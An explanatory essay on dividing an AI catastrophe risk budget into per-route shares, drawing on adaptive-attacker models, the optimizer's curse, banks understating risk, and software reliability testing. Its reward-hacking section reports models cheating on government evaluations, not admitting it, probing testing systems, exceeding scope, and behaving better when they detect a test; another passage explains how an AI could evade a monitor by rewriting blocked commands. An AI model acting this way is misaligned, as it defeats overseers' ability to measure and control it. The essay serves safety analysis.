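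P(catastrophe) ≤ q₁(b) + q₂(b) + … + q₁₀(b).

If each share is a worst-case bound, every qᵢ(b) is at most 1 in 10,000 for every possible b, so the total never exceeds 1 in 1,000. If the shares are averages, the company knows only that the total is 1 in 1,000 for typical behavior.

If every share is a worst-case bound, the system can concentrate on the loosest one without exceeding the budget. Suppose one route has a limit of 5.5 in 10,000 and the other nine have 0.5 each. A system that uses only the loosest route runs a risk of at most 5.5 in 10,000, which is well within the budget. But the guarantee fails if even one of the ten shares is an average, because the system may shift to the route for which the company knows only the average risk.

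Worst-case bounds require much more reliable safeguards. Against a system that finds every gap, each safeguard may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing one, instead of 1 in 100. The company can no longer count on the system seldom going near a gap, as the grid company did when it assumed that only 1 in 50 gaps in its specification would lead to a blackout. If the grid company's AI searches for gaps, the true figure could be much closer to 1 in 1.

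### Attackers who adapt

Analysts who protect American infrastructure from terrorism have often scored targets with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula ignores correlations among the three factors and that defenders cannot use the scores to divide their resources in the best way. Attackers adapt to what they learn, so the threat to a target depends partly on how vulnerable it is.

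The example's fault tree has the same weakness, because it multiplies the AI's 2 in 100 chance of issuing a harmful command by the monitor's 3 in 100 miss rate. Suppose the AI can predict which commands the monitor will miss. If it drops the ones the monitor would catch, it issues fewer harmful commands but just as many get through, so the risk stays the same. If it rewrites each blocked command until a version gets through, the monitor is useless and the chance of catastrophe rises to 2 in 100, twenty times the budget.

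Brown and Cox show how a risk ranking can become wrong when an attacker knows it. In their example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking chooses the middle one, because the defender may be ready for the top two and the bottom two will probably fail. Another attacker, who has no idea what will work, tries the attack the experts think is most likely to succeed. The ranking then comes true, but a random ranking would have come true in the same way. An AI system that had read its developer's safety case could likewise make the risk estimates in it wrong or self-fulfilling.

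Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and a successful attack kills 1 million people. The defender can defend heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. An attacker who can learn nothing more chooses B, but one who can find out whether B would work switches to A if B wouldn't. The table shows the resulting expected deaths. In the last column, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work.

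| Defense | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A conventional analysis would recommend defending heavily against B, but Brown and Cox advise a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn to minimize the worst expected loss. Here that means defending lightly against both. If the attacker knows nothing, this choice doubles the expected deaths from 60,000 to 120,000.

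### Evening out the worst losses

Cox's alternative to the formula is a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then chooses a defense with those responses in mind. Powell (2009) analyzes a game of this type in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, where a defender divides limited resources among several sites before the attacker picks one. This game always has a simple solution, unlike many games about dividing resources, whose solutions are very complicated.

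If the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, the defender should start by protecting the site with the highest expected loss. Once that loss falls to the level of the next-highest site, the defender should protect both, and so on until the money runs out.

An AI company could treat routes to harm in the same way. Suppose it has four units of money to divide between two routes, and each unit halves the chance that taking that route causes a catastrophe. Before any spending, that chance is 40 in 10,000 for route 1 and 10 in 10,000 for route 2. In typical use, the system takes route 1 in 20% of cases and route 2 in 80%.

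| Units spent on routes 1 and 2 | Risk if it takes route 1, per 10,000 | Risk if it takes route 2, per 10,000 | Risk in typical use, per 10,000 | Risk if it always takes the worse route, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 and 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Putting two units on each route is best if the system keeps behaving typically. Putting three on one route and one on the other raises the typical risk by a quarter but halves the worst case. Levy and Perl's exposure weights do the opposite by allowing a higher failure rate under rarer conditions. That makes sense for scratches on a camera lens, which a braking system cannot cause, but it is much riskier for conditions that an AI system can bring about itself.

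### The optimizer's curse

A search can go wrong even if nobody is trying to get around a limit. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest is more likely to be too high. In the paper's example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

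Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) replaced some of the paper's other simulated figures, which were wrong. In the corrected figures, the expected disappointment still shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

When a chooser picks the option with the lowest estimated risk, errors in the estimates make that option look safer than it is. Suppose several plans have the same true risk and each estimate is typically off by a factor of about three in either direction (a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude).

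| Plans compared | How many times safer the best-looking plan typically appears than it is |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | 270 |

A system that compares a million plans could therefore choose one that appears to meet the budget easily but exceeds it many times over. Iterative risk allocation has a milder version of this problem because it takes unused risk from the years that look safest, and the company is most likely to have underestimated the risk in those years.

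The usual correction is to move every estimate toward the typical value for plans of that kind, moving less reliable estimates further. But to do this, the company has to know how unreliable its estimates are.

### Banks that calculated their own risk

Some of the best evidence about human optimizers comes from banking. Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses. From 2007 the Basel II rules let German banks calculate part of this requirement with their own models. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it.

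Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, tested the banks' estimates against German loan records. Banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, so two banks could be lending to the same firm in the same year with only one bank's estimate affecting its capital requirement. When the estimate affected the requirement, banks reported a default probability 22–29% lower, which reduced the required capital by 12.5–17.5%. Losses and interest rates on those loans were similar or higher, and the interest rates suggest that the banks knew the loans were no safer. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for all loans under the new rules by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

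Banks understated risk most where they gained most from doing so. They understated it most for firms with low default probabilities, where a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital. Banks that were short of capital reported lower risk, and banks with more freedom over their models understated risk more.

Most of the problem was in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual 2010 default rates by about 1 percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The banks do not seem to have rewritten their old estimates, which did not change significantly when existing loans moved to the new rules. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. They consider other explanations but find it most natural to conclude that the banks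 "optimized" their capital requirements.

The ten-route model has the same structure. A risk model can be roughly right on average for the loans a bank used to make but wrong for the loans the bank chooses once the model determines its costs. A supervisor's approval did not prevent this. An AI company that estimates its own shares would have a similar motive, whether or not its AI also searches for gaps.

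### Reward hacking and test awareness

AI systems often get high scores in ways their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cybersecurity tests in which models had to find hidden text in a simulated environment. AISI counted an attempt to cheat whenever a model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. All five models tried to cheat at least some of the time, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss attempts. When AISI asked the models about their behavior, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

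A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model working on it tried to get into AISI's own testing systems, though it did no damage. When one backup pump fails, the other doesn't look for a different way to do the job, but this model looked for one when the error blocked the intended route. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Some of the model's usual safeguards were off.

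There is also some evidence that cheating is concentrated in a few environments. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's models through environments that offer tempting shortcuts. Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. But Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments, and only two had a substantial number of cases. A company that relied on the 10% average would overestimate cheating in most environments and underestimate it in those two.

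In one environment, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, tests will underestimate its share of the risk. Suppose the example company used tests to estimate the 2 in 100 chance that its AI issues a harmful command, and the AI behaved worse in use by the same ratio as Fable 5.2 did in that environment. The chance in use would be almost 10 in 100, and the total risk would be almost 5 in 1,000, nearly five times the budget.

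Models now commonly recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. A model can consider this without changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. It criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a company can't correct its test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

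None of these percentages is a probability of catastrophe, and a model that takes a shortcut to pass a test might never take one that could kill people. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more and concluded that the details of training matter a lot, so developers may be able to reduce the behavior. Until they do, a company has no good reason to assume that its system won't exploit a gap.

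### Making the shares hold

The most direct answer is to prove a worst-case bound for each share, since a proof that covers every possible action holds however hard the system searches. For the model itself this is rarely possible. Levy and Perl note that exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so known methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows, and they put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. In one comparison, an exact method needed hours for 300-neuron networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, and on slightly larger problems it had not finished after 24 hours. Random sampling took under 16 minutes. But sampling measures an average failure rate, so a searching system can exceed a share set that way.

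Proofs are more practical for conventional software around the model, such as a limiter that prevents a valve from opening too far whatever the AI requests. The limiter doesn't block routes to catastrophe that don't involve the valve.

A company could also restrict the search through quantilization, in which the system picks at random from, say, the best tenth of typical plans instead of always taking the best one. If 1 in 1,000 typical plans leads to catastrophe, at most 1 in 100 of the plans in the best tenth can do so, even if every dangerous plan is among them. This limit is ten times the average risk, so the average would have to be 1 in 10,000 to meet the example budget. The company would also lose the extra value of the very best plans.

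The limit gets weaker when a catastrophe requires several choices. If it requires two and the system draws each from the best tenth, the risk can be 100 times the average. Users can also undo the restriction by running the system 1,000 times and keeping the best answer.

Evening out the worst losses is cheaper than proof and doesn't require changing how the system searches. But the company has to know how dangerous each route is when the system takes it, and it may have seen that happen rarely or never. The method also covers only the routes on the company's list. If the system finds an eleventh route, the money spent on the other ten doesn't protect against it.

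A reserve is meant to cover such missing routes, but it leaves a smaller share for everything else. If the company holds back half of the budget, each of the ten routes gets 0.5 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The reserve may be plenty for random failures, because a system would seldom take a route that nobody had thought of by chance. A searching system is more likely to take one, because an unknown route has no safeguard. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that such a route exists and the system would find and use it, that risk alone is 20 times the reserve of 5 in 10,000.

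Banking regulators also use a kind of reserve that doesn't depend on a bank's own estimates. A leverage ratio requires a bank to hold capital in proportion to its total lending, however safe it considers the loans. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favor simpler rules like this one, together with strong capital standards. The designers of Basel II wanted to move away from flat rules because they require as much capital for safe loans as for risky ones, which gives banks a reason to prefer the risky ones.

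An AI regulator could likewise require certain safeguards, such as a second independent barrier, however low a company's risk estimate is. A company whose system was already safe would pay for protection it didn't need, and making the system even safer would not reduce the requirement.

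## Whether small shares can be checked by testing or argument

A company has to support a claimed probability of 1 in 100,000 with tests or an argument, because an inspector can't observe it directly the way they can observe whether a second barrier has been installed. Dividing the budget makes both the testing and the argument harder.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a system exactly that bad would pass them all only 5% of the time:

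e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 1,500 patients had a stroke, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

| Limit to confirm | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 3 in 100 (harmful commands the example's monitor may miss) | About 100 |
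| 1 in 1,000 (the whole example budget) | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (one of 100 equal shares) | 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion per hour (the aviation limit) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

For the example budget, a trial is a complete five-year deployment. Confirming the total would take 15,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, and confirming one share would take 1.5 million. If the company could run 10,000 separate copies at once, these times would fall to 1.5 years and 150 years.

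Confirming any one share therefore takes a hundred times as many trials as confirming the total. Testing each of the 100 failure conditions separately would take 30 million trials in all. Even then, some of the 100 conclusions would probably be wrong if every condition were just over its limit. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the company would need about 760,000 trials for each, and more if it used a sequential test.

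The company can use two redundant safeguards to reduce the testing it needs, but only if it shows that their misses are independent. It can then multiply their miss rates, and safeguards that each miss 1 command in 100 need only about 300 test commands each.

### Software that takes a million years to test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long a tester would wait to see one failure in software with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces it to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough idea of the failure rate.

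Testing can still take far too long when developers fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. For a slower system with one input a minute and a target failure probability of one in a billion per hour, finding the last fault would take 42 years, even if tests ran a thousand times faster than real time.

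In their example of redundancy, three versions of a program vote once a second, and each is wrong one time in a million. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, its chance of failing in any hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing also can't show whether the versions fail independently. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict. A tester who ran them for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure.

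Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered good engineering practice as evidence. They concluded that the available methods, even combined, would often fall several orders of magnitude short of what some systems require. Society could then accept limited confidence, relax the requirement or do without the system.

Computers have since become fast enough to simulate enormous numbers of tests. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers then have to trust the simulator and whatever decides which results are correct. Littlewood and Strigini also say that they never proposed a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000, although others credit them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for.

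An AI company can simulate millions of conversations, but it can't have people read them all, so it would probably use another AI model to pick out the harmful ones. If that model completely fails to detect one kind of harm, 300,000 clean results are no evidence about how often that harm occurs.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Testers usually have some information before they start. Bayesian methods let them combine test results with a prior, which describes what they believed beforehand. A complete prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would allow.

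Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Suppose assessors have confidence θ that a car meets its design goal, a fatal accident rate of at most ε per mile. After n miles without a fatal accident, the worst-case odds that the rate is below some higher limit p are

θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)).

Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of at least 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set p at the 2013 rate for American drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε at a hundredth of that.

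| Confidence in the design goal before road tests | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| None stated (rule of three) | 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

Good earlier evidence reduces the testing by three-quarters. If the company were already 90% sure of a rate a hundred times lower than a share of 1 in 100,000, the same formula would reduce the trials for that share from 300,000 to about 75,000, which is still too many five-year deployments to run. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessors stated no belief about rates below that goal.

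The 90% also needs support. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems that passed the same checks later proved sound. AI developers have no such record for catastrophic failures. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Each update weakens the evidence from earlier testing. Suppose a car has driven the necessary 69 million miles and the manufacturer then changes its software. The new version needs about 19 million more miles without a fatal accident if assessors are 99% sure that it is no worse than the old one. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version needed. An AI company that replaces its model every few months would face this problem each time.

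A regulator may care more about whether a system will get through its planned use than about its failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that it will. The table applies this result to assessors who are 90% sure that a system has practically no chance of failing but have no opinion about how unreliable it is if they are wrong.

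| Failure-free testing, compared with planned use | Worst-case chance of failure in planned use |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The same amount | 2.6% |
| 10 times as much | 0.4% |
| 100 times as much | 0.04% |

To show by testing that it meets the example budget, the company would need 200 years of testing, about 40 times the planned use. For a share of 1 in 100,000, it would need almost 20,000 years.

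These calculations treat the tests as independent, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a similar 2022 analysis, a cautious assessor who suspects correlation eventually loses confidence as successful tests accumulate, because a very long run of successes could also mean that the tests keep repeating one easy situation.

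### Estimating rare AI failures from small samples

Researchers have tried to learn more from each test by recording near misses. RoMA, an existing statistical method used by Levy and Perl, records how much confidence a neural network gave to its most likely wrong answer for each disturbed image. If these scores follow a normal distribution, a modest sample is enough to calculate how often one would be high enough to cause an error, even if the sample contains no errors. Levy and Perl report that the results were within 1% of exact calculations on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

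The method depends on the shape of the curve far beyond the data, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a normal distribution. Suppose an error requires a score five standard deviations above the average. The probability of that is 1 in 3.5 million under a normal curve and 1 in 8,700 under a logistic curve, which has a similar bell shape. The second estimate is 400 times the first, yet a few dozen scores would hardly distinguish the two curves.

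Poor records can also spoil the estimate. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's next move or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. Many logs would record only four failures. The researchers show that assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Labeling a false alarm is also difficult, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and analysts have to reconstruct it with a simulation. A company whose monitor blocks an AI's commands would have the same difficulty.

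Language models are also hard to test because small changes in wording can change the result. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes to the prompt. A thousand tests with one phrasing may therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

Results also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit of an AI company can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that findings expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. They describe four levels of assurance for such audits and consider the top two not yet feasible.

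### The chance that the argument is wrong

If testing can't confirm a small share, the company has to rely on reasoning, such as a fault tree or a proof. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

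Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible flaw.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a disastrous black hole. Even if there were only a one in a billion chance that human error had made this estimate wrong, and a one in a billion chance of disaster in that case, the total would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is still tiny but 22 orders of magnitude higher.

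For the example company, suppose its safety argument puts the five-year risk at exactly 1 in 1,000. If the argument has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk would then be 1 in 10, the total is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002,

or twice the budget.

Now suppose the company divides the budget into 100 shares of 1 in 100,000 and writes a separate argument for each. Every argument again has a 1% chance of a flaw. Because each covers only one failure condition, suppose a flaw leaves a 1 in 100 chance of that condition instead of 1 in 10. The risk from each condition is then

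0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011,

which is 11 times its share, and the 100 conditions add up to 1.1%. Making every calculated risk ten times smaller would reduce the total only to 1.0%. The arguments might also share a single flaw, such as a wrong assumption about how people use the system. If all 100 were right or wrong together and the conditions were otherwise independent, the total would be about 0.7%, still seven times the budget.

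To keep one of these conditions within its share, the company would need the chance of a flaw to be below 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that people reach that level. One analysis estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another found errors in about 11% of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures are only a rough guide, because many errors do not affect a paper's conclusion and a safety argument may get more checking than a paper.

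The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean a lower true risk is reasonable when the calculated risk is 50%, but not when it is one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that no evidence could ever be enough, because every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two arguments for a share each have a 1% chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the flaw term drops from ten times the share to a tenth of it. The company would have to show that the arguments don't share a mistake, as it would with two monitors.

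A second, weaker claim can also help. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident risk of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, but 10% have a risk of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the manufacturer could also show that the risk would be at most 1 in 10,000 even if its main argument were wrong, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. Safe operation under close monitoring would gradually lower it further. This supports small, reversible launches, but only where an early failure would not itself be the catastrophe.

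### Calculated and observed rates

The Space Shuttle shows how far a risk estimate can be from the truth. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. In a reassessment published in 2011, it estimated that the risk had been roughly 1 in 10 on the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 on the last ones. The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weak evidence of safety, since by the rule of three they showed only that the risk was likely below 1 in 8.

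*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares Challenger with AI, notes that NASA's estimates at the time were not based on large statistical trials. The paper argues that people who can't avoid a decision have to work with rough expert judgments anyway. The engineers' judgment was close to the shuttle's actual failure record.

The accident rate of nuclear reactors has been closer to the calculated rate, but still higher. Risk studies of American plants typically put the chance of core damage at a few in 100,000 per reactor per year. Worldwide, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 4,000 per year. The comparison is rough, because Chernobyl had a very different design and operators made changes after each accident. The United States alone has had one such accident at a large commercial reactor in about 5,000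 reactor-years. That record is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per year, so even decades of operation at dozens of plants cannot show whether reactors meet the guideline of 1 in 10,000.

Airliners have the best record, with roughly one fatal accident in several million flights in recent years. That is better than the one in a million per hour that British regulators started from in the 1960s. But some types have been much worse than the average. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice in roughly half a million flights before regulators grounded it, a rate around a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. This matches Strigini's example, in which most certified aircraft are as safe as their makers calculated and a few are far less safe.

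AI catastrophe has no comparable record, and informed people disagree widely about the risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an excellent record, gave 0.38%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. These figures cover all AI until 2100, not one company's system for five years. Still, people who differ eightfold on the total risk have little basis for agreeing whether one failure condition in one deployment has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.
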